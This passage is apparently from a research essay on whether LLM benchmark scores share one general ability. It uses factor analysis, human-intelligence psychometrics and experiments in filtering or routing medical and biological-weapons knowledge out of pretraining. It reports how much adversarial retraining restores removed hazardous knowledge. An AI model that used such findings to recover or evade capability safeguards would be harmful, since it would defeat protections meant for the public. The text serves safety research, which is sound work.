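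Answers to different questions, within or across benchmarks, can also be related for reasons other than the ability of interest. For example, a model that handles one answer format badly will get many otherwise unrelated questions wrong. Factor analysis normally assumes that the factors explain all of the relationship between answers. Hardy and colleagues tested six possible structures, and in every one some pairs of answers were still related after accounting for the factors. When they shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's name is only a rough guide to which of its questions belong together.

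### How the method changes the count

Principal component analysis models all the variance in the table, while factor analysis models only the variance that tests share, leaving out the part unique to each test, such as noise or a quirk of its format. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable. In a table where every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, a single factor accounts for all the shared variance but only 73% of the total. Kearns's 72% is a share of the shared variance, while Haznitrama and colleagues' 75% is a share of the total.

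Rotation matters even more. Factors work like the axes on a map, which a researcher can turn to make them easier to interpret without moving any of the points. Suppose there are two mathematics tests and two coding tests, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.6. One correct description has a general factor that explains 70% of the variance and a second factor, explaining 10%, that separates mathematics from coding. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a mathematics factor and a coding factor that explain 40% each, and no general factor. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations exactly.

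Much of the conflict between one factor and several comes from whether a study allows its factors to correlate. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that allows this, and found correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling. Three correlated abilities are compatible with a general factor above them. Maimon and colleagues assumed uncorrelated factors, which tends to divide a general factor among the specific ones. They describe their choice of eight factors as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

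Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with a variance above 1, which is the variance of a single standardised test, and checked that together the factors explained at least 85% of the total. But chance alone can push a component above 1, and in a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, more than a dozen components would pass. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding one in random tables of the same shape. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis and kept one factor. In Krakauer's data, no second component passed in any of the seven groups of models and tests he checked. Some of Maimon and colleagues' factors also look weak. The task most strongly connected to their "social and ethical judgment" factor has a weight of only 0.38, compared with 0.86 for the factor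 covering everyday language understanding.

Maimon and colleagues argue that factor analysis summarises models better than principal components. They compared both methods with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those rankings, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent average from principal components. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86. The eight factors may help describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they were not needed to measure its overall quality.

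Kearns's view that the dominant component is mostly a proxy for language model size rests largely on a comparison of factor models. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns instead used a model in which size affects every ability and scores follow an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the same model without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the factor, with size making little difference. The number of parameters also accounts for less than half of the dominant factor's variance. Kearns's more accurate predictions on unfamiliar tests are weak support too, since the errors were smaller than those of Ruan and colleagues' method on only 12 of 19 puzzles, and the average improvement could easily be due to chance.

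### What the general component leaves over

Epoch AI's second component shows most clearly how developers differ. It has large positive weights on simulated office work (The Agent Company), operating a computer (OSUniverse and OSWorld) and Factorio, a game about building factories. It has negative weights on questions about videos, predicting physical events from pictures and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore called the component "Claudiness" and attributes it to Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding.

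The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, which has only positive weights, so some of its own weights must be negative. A high score on it means that a model is better at agent tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than other models at about the same general level. The negative weights therefore don't mean that Claude models are bad at mathematics.

The evidence for this component is modest. In a parallel analysis, it was only just larger than the second component of random data. Filling in missing scores may also have strengthened it. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores are filled in from theirs, which makes Claude models look more distinctive than they are. Still, the component matches Anthropic's public statements and products, and noise would be unlikely to place five models from one company at one end and five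 from another company at the other.

Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence that developers can change a specific ability. They separated a general factor from a factor specific to each benchmark, and estimated how model size and training affected each. On their scale, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 but changed most of the specific factors by 0.13 or less. The exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which rose by 0.52. Larger models seem to gain more knowledge than the increase in their general ability would predict.

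Instruction tuning, a common way of fine-tuning models to follow users' requests, had nearly the opposite profile. It raised the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 1.82 and lowered the general factor by only 0.22. It also lowered the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, by 1.03, but this estimate was much less stable. These estimates come from models that happened to differ in training, so other differences between the models could explain part of the result. Burnell and colleagues had found something similar in older models, where those with instruction tuning did better on reasoning and worse on language modelling.

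Krakauer removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces this result. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so each model's residuals add up to about zero, and a model that is above the prediction on some tests has to be below it on others. Five quantities of equal variance that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −1/4. Krakauer's average is almost exactly that, so it is not evidence for his conclusion that gains on one kind of task, such as code, come at the expense of another, such as science.

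Residuals on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) were positively correlated, as were those on competition mathematics and GPQA. Correlations between the two groups were negative, most strongly between GSM8K and GPQA (−0.80). Some models may therefore be relatively better at routine step-by-step tasks and others at very hard questions, but 19 models are too few to establish this.

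### Whether the benchmarks measure what their names claim

Researchers who use methods from psychology also adopt its standard of construct validity, meaning that a test should measure the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns requires that tests of the same ability correlate with each other, and that they correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark correlates just as well with geography trivia as with another mathematics benchmark, there is little reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's median correlations, 0.79 between tests of the same ability and 0.68 between tests of different abilities, meet the first requirement easily and the second only narrowly.

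For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the makers said they tested with the abilities the questions demand. The two lists had nothing in common for nine of the benchmarks, including sets of law-school and civil-service exam questions. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its name may mostly test knowledge, so scores on two benchmarks with different names can correlate because both test the same thing.

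The team instead defines the abilities in advance. Its method, ADeLe, rates every question on 18 scales, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences, and then estimates how demanding a question each model can handle on each scale. A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, and the team reports that it predicts success on unfamiliar tasks well. However, someone still has to choose the scales, and scoring models on 18 scales doesn't prove that 18 separate abilities exist.

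The team also objects that index scores depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges this about its own index, which it fits to all the data at once, so a model's score can change when new models or tests are added. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI includes any model with at least four scores and gives more weight to more informative benchmarks. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, partly because it is calculated from them, but its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

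Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. A single number can therefore track general progress well and still not reveal that an otherwise unremarkable model is unusually good at something dangerous, such as hacking.

Small differences in rank mean even less. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by their estimate of the general factor, after adjusting for who submitted each model and how they had trained it. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

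### What every method finds, and whether the general component is shrinking

All the studies found that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. The average or median correlation between tests was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data, 0.64 in Kearns's, 0.73 in both Ilić and Gignac's and Epoch AI's, and 0.82 in Krakauer's. The correlations stayed positive on average after Kearns removed the effect of model size (0.48) and after Krakauer removed the effect of release date (0.71). Hardy and colleagues found that a structure with a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark reproduced the correlations between questions worse than any other structure they tested. In every analysis that let one dimension explain as much as it could, that dimension explained several times as much as the next.

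Studies also find differences between models that the general factor doesn't explain, although the number and names of these differences vary. In the highest estimate for a large sample, from Haznitrama and colleagues' study of 156 models, the general factor explains 75% of the variance, which leaves a quarter to specific strengths and noise. The case for a separate skill is strongest for instruction-following, because a known training method changes it.

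It is less clear whether the general component is shrinking as developers specialise. Krakauer divided his models into four periods and analysed the same four benchmarks in each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after that. He attributes the fall to specialisation, above all to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

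The last figure comes from four models, which can differ from their average in only three independent ways. Even columns of unrelated random numbers would therefore give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. Krakauer calls the apparent second factor in this period a descriptive observation that nobody can test with so few models.

The earlier fall rests on slightly more data. With GPQA added as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that the general improvement over time cannot explain this, since models within a period are only months apart. But the first period lasted about a year and the second only six months, so models in the first could differ more in ability. In the example above, halving the spread of general ability and changing nothing else lowered the share from 92% to 75%. Average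 scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which brought the stronger models closer to the maximum scores. When Krakauer instead pooled all the models up to each date, the first component's share on the four benchmarks never dropped below 90%.

Other studies cannot settle the question, because each covered a single set of models. Epoch AI's lower share, about half, might reflect specialisation among recent models, but it also included vision and agent tasks that the older studies lacked. A proper test would run the same hard, unsaturated benchmarks on dozens of models from each of several years, with a similar spread of general ability each year.

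## Whether a shared component means a single shared ability

Benchmark scores rise together in every study, so the first premise of the argument against selective delay holds. The second premise is that they rise together because models have one underlying ability. This is true in Epoch AI's "deep" world but false in its "contingent" world, where developers have to train each ability separately.

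Epoch AI finds examples of both narrow and general systems in the history of AI. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

In the contingent world, developers pay for every gain on every benchmark, so a developer can hold back hacking by no longer paying to improve it. This doesn't work in the deep world, because there is no separate spending on hacking to cut.

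### Ten skills and one correlation table

An invented example shows why we can't tell from the scores whether a shared component is a single shared ability. Suppose we have many models' scores on ten skills, one of which is hacking. Each score is the sum of two terms: F, which is the same for all ten of a model's skills, and U, which is specific to each skill. Across models, F has a variance of 3, each U has a variance of 1, and the terms are unrelated to one another.

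Each score then has a variance of 4. Any two skills have only F in common, so they correlate at 3/4, or 0.75. By the formula for equally correlated benchmarks, the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.75)/10, or 77.5%, of the variance, and the other nine components explain 2.5% each. These figures are similar to those researchers find in real tables.

The calculation works for any F. F could be an ability inside the model, as in the deep world, or it could be the developer's budget, since a rich company buys good training data for all ten skills and a poor one buys little for any of them. The correlations are 0.75 in both cases, so collecting another thousand models would measure them more precisely without showing which F produced them.

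The two cases differ in what happens when a developer cancels the training for one skill. Take a model with F equal to 10, measured from its level before any of this training. If F is a budget, cancelling the hacking training means the model loses 10 points on hacking and none on the other nine skills. If F is an ability, the model still gains those 10 points on hacking from whatever raised it in general. The developer then controls only hacking's own term, which typically varies by about one point. Lowering F's contribution to hacking by five points would also lower every other skill by five points.

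### When training on one skill partly helps the others

The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds, since practice at one skill often teaches something useful for another. Suppose a developer spends the same amount of training, B, on each of the ten skills. A unit of training raises its own skill by 1 point and each of the other nine by c points. The score on any skill is then

B + 9cB + U = (1 + 9c)B + U.

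If the developer cancels the hacking training, hacking loses B but keeps the 9cB from training on the other skills. Its spillover share is therefore 9c/(1 + 9c). Each other skill loses cB. The last column below uses the rule from the first section that a spillover share of s delays an ability by (1 − s)/s generations of models.

| Help to each other skill (c) | Hacking gain that arrives anyway | Gain the other nine keep | Delay to hacking, in generations |
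|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | no limit |
| 1/9 | 50% | 94% | 1 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 92% | 1/3 |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 1/9 |

All four rows are compatible with the same correlation table, as long as budgets differ enough between developers to give (1 + 9c)B a variance of 3. The scores alone are not enough to work out c, because a low c with widely different budgets gives the same scores as a high c with similar budgets.

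The top row is the contingent world and the bottom row is the deep world, where training on any skill helps all ten equally. The 10% loss in the bottom row comes only from doing a tenth less training. If the developer spent the saved effort on the other nine skills, all ten, including hacking, would return to their old level.

The example simplifies real training. Practice at coding presumably improves hacking more than practice at poetry does, so c would differ from pair to pair, and it need not be the same in both directions. Returns to training also diminish. Still, the example shows that asking whether a model has one ability or many is too coarse. A developer needs to know how much of a particular dangerous skill the model gains from learning everything else.

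### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a shared component means a single shared ability. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman measured how finely people could discriminate in three senses and correlated the results with three gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive. They averaged 0.38, or 0.54 after he corrected for measurement error. He argued that a correlation too large to be due to chance measures "something common to both series".

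Spearman knew that a shared component could mean different things. He wrote that two investors' fortunes rise and fall together if they own shares in the same company, whereas the weather was supposed to follow sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. He thought the distinction superficial, and left the psychological nature of the common element for later work. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, date his full theory to 1927. By then he was proposing that a stable trait, g, which nobody can observe directly, produces the test scores.

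Spearman's main evidence was a pattern he called a hierarchy. He could arrange the tests so that the correlations fell steadily along each row and down each column of the table, and any two columns were nearly proportional. A single general factor produces this pattern, but Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce it without one.

Thomson simulated each pupil by throwing 145 dice. The pupil's score on each of ten "tests" was the total of a particular set of those dice. 109 dice counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards two or more, but none counted towards more than five. Tests correlated because they shared dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

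Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate the test scores of a class of 36, with no general factor built in. Spearman's criterion for a hierarchy should be about 1 when a general factor is present, but the criterion averaged 1.04 for these dice. Thomson also calculated the correlations for a set of dice that did have a general factor, with 19 dice counting towards every test. The two tables of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than 1,000 pupils.

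Spearman objected that Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but argued that it and others like it would pass Spearman's tests for a general factor. He also warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics left the question open.

Thomson later found a version that needed no careful arrangement. *A Gaggle of g's* traces his theory from the dice to what he called sampled bonds. In this theory, the mind has a large number of small elements, or bonds, and each test uses some of them. If one test uses a fraction p of the bonds, chosen at random, and another uses a fraction q, they have a fraction pq in common, so the dice formula gives a correlation of pq/√(pq), or √(pq). If every test uses three quarters of the bonds, every pair correlates at 0.75, as in the ten-skill table, but this model assumes neither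 a single ability nor a budget.

If abilities drew on sampled bonds, there would be no general factor, but a developer would still find it hard to remove one ability alone. If hacking used a random three quarters of a model's parts, deleting those parts would leave every other skill with only about a quarter of the parts it uses. So refuting the second premise would not by itself show that a developer can remove a dangerous ability with little damage to the others.

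Brain injuries provide some evidence against sampling in people, because they sometimes cause a very specific impairment, whereas sampling predicts a general one. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists this among the objections raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. They also objected that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks must use many of the same elements.

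These injuries show that a person can lose one ability and keep the rest, even though test scores across the population have a strong general factor. Spearman's theory allows this, because damage to a specific ability need not affect g. So even a real general factor does not rule out removing one ability. It is a bigger obstacle to withholding one, because in Spearman's theory g supports each ability whether or not anyone trains that ability separately.

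Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which they call mutualism. Suppose researchers measured water quality, plant life and animal life in many small lakes and found that good lakes were better on every measure. They would have a general factor for lakes, but ecologists would explain it by the way species support one another. In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. In the model, each ability x_i grows according to

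dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i x_i Σ M_ij x_j / K_i.

The first part is growth that slows as the ability nears its own limit, K_i, with a_i setting the speed. The second part is the added growth from every other ability x_j, with strength M_ij. Growth stops when each ability reaches its own limit plus what the others contribute, x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were unrelated to one another. With no mutual help, the correlations between abilities were near zero. When each ability helped every other with a strength (M_ij) of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and factor analysis found one dominant factor. A separate simulation with no mutual help, but with limits that correlated at 0.5, produced nearly the same result. In some special cases the two models are mathematically equivalent. Under mutualism,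 people with equally high scores may have little in common, because one might score high because of an exceptional memory and another because of a gift for language.

The equation also predicts the effect of an intervention. The average limit in the simulation was 3, so each ability settles at 12, of which 3 comes from its own limit and 9 from the other abilities. If one ability's limit falls almost to zero, that ability still reaches about 8.6, a spillover share of about 71%, and the others drop from 12 to 11.4. If something keeps the ability at zero, the others drop to 10. If a language model worked like this, a developer could delay a skill a little with a small loss in the others, or remove it completely with a larger loss.

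Measurements over time can help choose between these theories. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than the g theory. Some outside cause, such as good schooling, could still have helped with both, but testing people twice made it possible to tell which ability came first, which a single round of testing cannot do.

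### Where the comparison with people fails

Correlations between test scores are even harder to interpret for language models than for people. Krakauer points out that psychologists test members of a natural population, whereas developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers tune them for benchmarks that they know about in advance. Each of these could make scores on different tests rise together without a common ability.

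Krakauer tested whether the pattern reflects how models work or only which models are in the table. He removed the first component from scores on four benchmarks in two successive periods and checked whether the remaining correlations had the same sign in both. Four of the six did, and he concluded that the broad structure comes from the models themselves. But all four were negative, and removing the first component tends to make the remaining correlations negative anyway, so the matching signs are weak evidence. The pattern would also be stable if companies kept the same spending habits across both periods.

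Some researchers think evaluators don't need to assume a hidden ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate generality, which is good average performance over many tasks, from realism, the belief that some inner property produces it. In their example, an engineer building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can optimise its performance across all three sports without believing in a general athletic ability. This is a good reason not to infer an inner trait from a high average, but it concerns how to evaluate models. It does not show that no such trait exists, and the engineer's robot might well have one.

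Researchers can also run experiments on language models that they can't run on people. A developer can train two copies of a model that differ in only one part of their training, or damage a copy and compare it with the original. Nobody can raise the same child twice and leave out one subject the second time, and brain injuries happen at random, usually to people who weren't tested beforehand.

### An attempt to recover causes from a leaderboard

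Training many copies is expensive, so Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, looked for causes in existing scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most of the leaderboard's models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A strong base model raises all of its descendants' scores, so the scores correlate even if fine-tuning one ability never affects another. Jin and colleagues therefore identified the base model of each of 3,360 models and analyzed the descendants of each base separately.

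Among the eight most common base models, the descendants of five had similar principal components, while those of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B looked quite different. Jin and colleagues later dropped one of the five, Qwen2-7B, because their method fitted better without it. This left more than 1,500 models built on two versions of Llama and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

Their method assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of three hidden abilities, with the same weights for all four bases. Fine-tuning gives each ability an independent push, which can also spread to abilities later in a fixed causal order. To find these pushes, the method relies on the fact that a mixture of independent influences looks more like a bell curve than the separate influences do. It then searches for the one order that best fits all four bases. The estimated pushes were nearly independent, with an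 average squared overlap of at most 0.04.

The method found an order in which general ability comes first, instruction-following second and advanced mathematics last. General ability corresponds to scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. These scores depended largely on pretraining compute, and fine-tuning changed them little. Jin and colleagues suggest that mathematics comes last because solving a problem requires reading the instructions correctly and giving the answer in the right format.

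This gives the second premise less support than it first appears to. A general ability affects everything after it, but the weights that Jin and colleagues report for the links imply that between 62% and 86% of the variation in instruction-following came from influences specific to it, depending on the base. General ability accounted for the rest, so both a and b would be well above zero in the equation T = aG + bS.

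Jin and colleagues also tested the result by fine-tuning four base models directly on IFEval, a test of instruction following. One of them, Gemma-2-9B, was not in the group that the method had fitted. The scores below are percentages.

| Base model | IFEval | Competition mathematics | Largest change on the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 1 point |
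| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 3 points |

Jin and colleagues take the gains in mathematics as support for their causal order, but only the two Qwen models gained. More importantly, instruction-following scores rose by 17 to 47 points while no other score moved by more than five. Training on the same kind of task as the benchmark probably inflated that gain, and instruction following may be easier to isolate than most skills. They did not run the same test on mathematics, because fine-tuning on it often makes a model lose other abilities.

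The causal order rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the leaderboard data. If contributors who worked hard on instruction-following usually worked hard on mathematics too, the influences on the two abilities would not be independent, and the method could mistake the contributors' effort for an effect of one ability on the other, as in a smaller version of the contingent world. Comparing only models with the same base also removes the differences that arise in pretraining, where a general ability would mostly come from. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the four bases, and the fitted relations predicted the scores of some other models badly.

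### Evidence that could decide the matter

Interventions provide much better evidence than further correlations. A developer can leave out the training aimed at one skill and test how well the model learns it anyway. A developer can also erase a skill from a finished model and test which other abilities get worse. The four explanations predict different combinations of results from these two tests.

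| Explanation | Hacking, if a developer leaves out hacking training | Other skills, if a developer erases hacking |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Arrives nearly in full | Stay about the same, unless the erasure damages the general ability |
| Separate training for each skill | Stays where it was | Stay the same |
| Overlapping parts | Arrives nearly in full | Fall sharply |
| Mutual support | Arrives in part | Fall somewhat |

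Both kinds of experiment can mislead. Careless erasure can damage parts of the model unrelated to hacking, so a fall in other scores might only reflect a poor method. The result is more informative if the other skills hold up, because a poor method would be unlikely to leave them intact by accident. When a developer instead leaves out some of the training, the comparison is fair only if the two models are otherwise alike, including in how much training they get in total.

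Researchers have run experiments of the first kind by leaving subjects out of pretraining text, and developers have tried leaving out hacking practice. Each result applies most directly to the omitted skill.

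## Leaving a subject out of the training data

Researchers can test whether an ability arrives untaught by deleting its subject from the pretraining text, a method known as data filtering.

### How filtering works

Filtering has four steps. Researchers first label the pretraining text, usually with a classifier (a small model trained to sort text by subject), because hundreds of millions of documents are too many to read. They then delete the text the classifier flags and train a model on the rest. Finally, they compare this model with one trained the same way on all the text, testing both the target ability and the abilities they want to keep.

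In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the ability to remove and biology as the closest ability to keep. Medicine stood in for a dangerous ability because the models they could afford to train were too small to show real ones. They counted pharmaceuticals, human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or biochemistry with no medical use.

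To get examples of medical text, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them responding to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features that responded to medicine, and counted a token as medical if at least two of these responded very strongly to it, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one of them responded at all. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads each passage in both directions, since "virus" may mean a disease or a computer program depending on the words around it. The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens.

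Earlier projects had dropped whole documents, but about 77% of the documents in the pretraining text contained some medical tokens. In the 18% that a document classifier flagged, about half the tokens were not medical. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens, using either loss masking or token removal. With loss masking, medical tokens stay in the model's input, but training never adjusts its weights to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

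### What a model loses without medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token, on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields. They then converted the losses into a compute slowdown. Take a filtered model trained with compute C_f, and let C_b be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. Then

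slowdown = C_f / C_b.

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. An ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute would therefore predict medical text as well as the model trained with medical tokens removed.

The researchers gave each model text in proportion to its parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model with 22 million. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model in the series had more than 22 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a trend line.

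A 7,000-fold slowdown also sounds larger than the change in loss it represents, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher.

On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. They learned almost none of what these exams test from the rest of the text, so the spillover share was close to zero. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about other sciences and non-scientific subjects. In open-ended answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes.

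Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, which lie close to the boundary the researchers had drawn around medicine. To see how this loss changes with the amount of text removed, they trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how readily the classifier flagged text, so that it deleted between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. Deleting more text made the models worse at medicine and at everything else, so a developer who wants a model to know almost nothing about medicine has to accept some loss in neighbouring subjects.

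Rathi and Radford also found that, across all the sizes they tested, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size in medicine. This is evidence against the worry that stronger models will work out more of the missing information for themselves, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. The two researchers warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses.

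A developer has to start filtering early. When the researchers used unfiltered text for the first 40% of training, filtering became about ten times less effective. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model therefore cannot filter it out without repeating most of pretraining. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the missing subject back into a filtered model with fairly little compute and offer that version only to trusted users.

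### Removing knowledge related to biological weapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on a subject closer to a real danger and with larger models, of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tried to keep out knowledge that overlaps with what a maker of biological weapons would need but is fairly harmless by itself. They extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. A milder version passed the flagged mid-training documents to a classifier, which let about half of them back in. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training.

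*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 44% of the text flagged by the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was hazardous biology, so the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on unrelated abilities, measured with MMLU questions outside biology and tests of common sense and reading comprehension. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little text to make up for what had been removed.

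Measuring the target knowledge took care because models can guess well on multiple-choice tests. On the standard benchmark, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options, and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with the best post-training safeguards.

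Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the forbidden subject, using 305 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training safeguards survived. But this was only about 0.06% of the tokens used in the models' original training, so the experiment provides little evidence about an opponent with a large budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, but expect good data to be harder to obtain than more training steps, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models can still use information about the subject when someone supplies it, for example through a search tool.

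### Which abilities filtering suits

Filtering has worked badly on some other targets. Two teams removed toxic or generally harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true only of propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, because these don't require precise knowledge. They think scientific knowledge can be filtered out because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments covered only biological knowledge.

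A later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), supports part of the distinction. It concludes that filtering whole fields of science or engineering builds durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours. But the review also lists niche scientific topics among the failures. The hypothesis does not predict this, because a niche topic is precise knowledge from very few documents. A likely explanation is that the rest of the field stays in the training data and teaches most of what the missing documents would have. If so, narrower deletions have a higher spillover share. The comparison is rough, because developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

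### Steering a subject into parameters that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, and the model still learns from any passage that the classifier misses. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative that keeps all the text but controls where in the network the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tried it on a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove.

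In each layer, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology.

1. On articles labelled as biology, the whole network processed the text, but training adjusted only the reserved parameters.
2. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
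3. On everything else, training proceeded normally.
4. At the end, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which deleted what those parameters had learned.

The method tolerates bad labels because once the reserved parameters handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is a leak of less than 1% of the missed text into the rest of the network. With plain filtering, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

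A test on Wikipedia compared gradient routing with two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient routing left the model knowing less biology than either filter did. Its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment fell between that of the two filtered models, and its performance on general subjects dropped by as much as if it had been trained with 5 to 6% less compute. Even the weak filter made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects, so models evidently learn some chemistry and medicine from biology articles. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of retraining after gradient routing, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after unlearning, which removes knowledge from a finished model.

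This result counts against the idea that every ability must draw on a large share of a model's parts, since biology fitted into a few percent of the network and deleting that part did little harm. However, the researchers forced this separation, so the result does not show that ordinary models keep their subjects apart. The models were also tiny, and the team judged them by loss alone.

### When the omitted subject is code or mathematics

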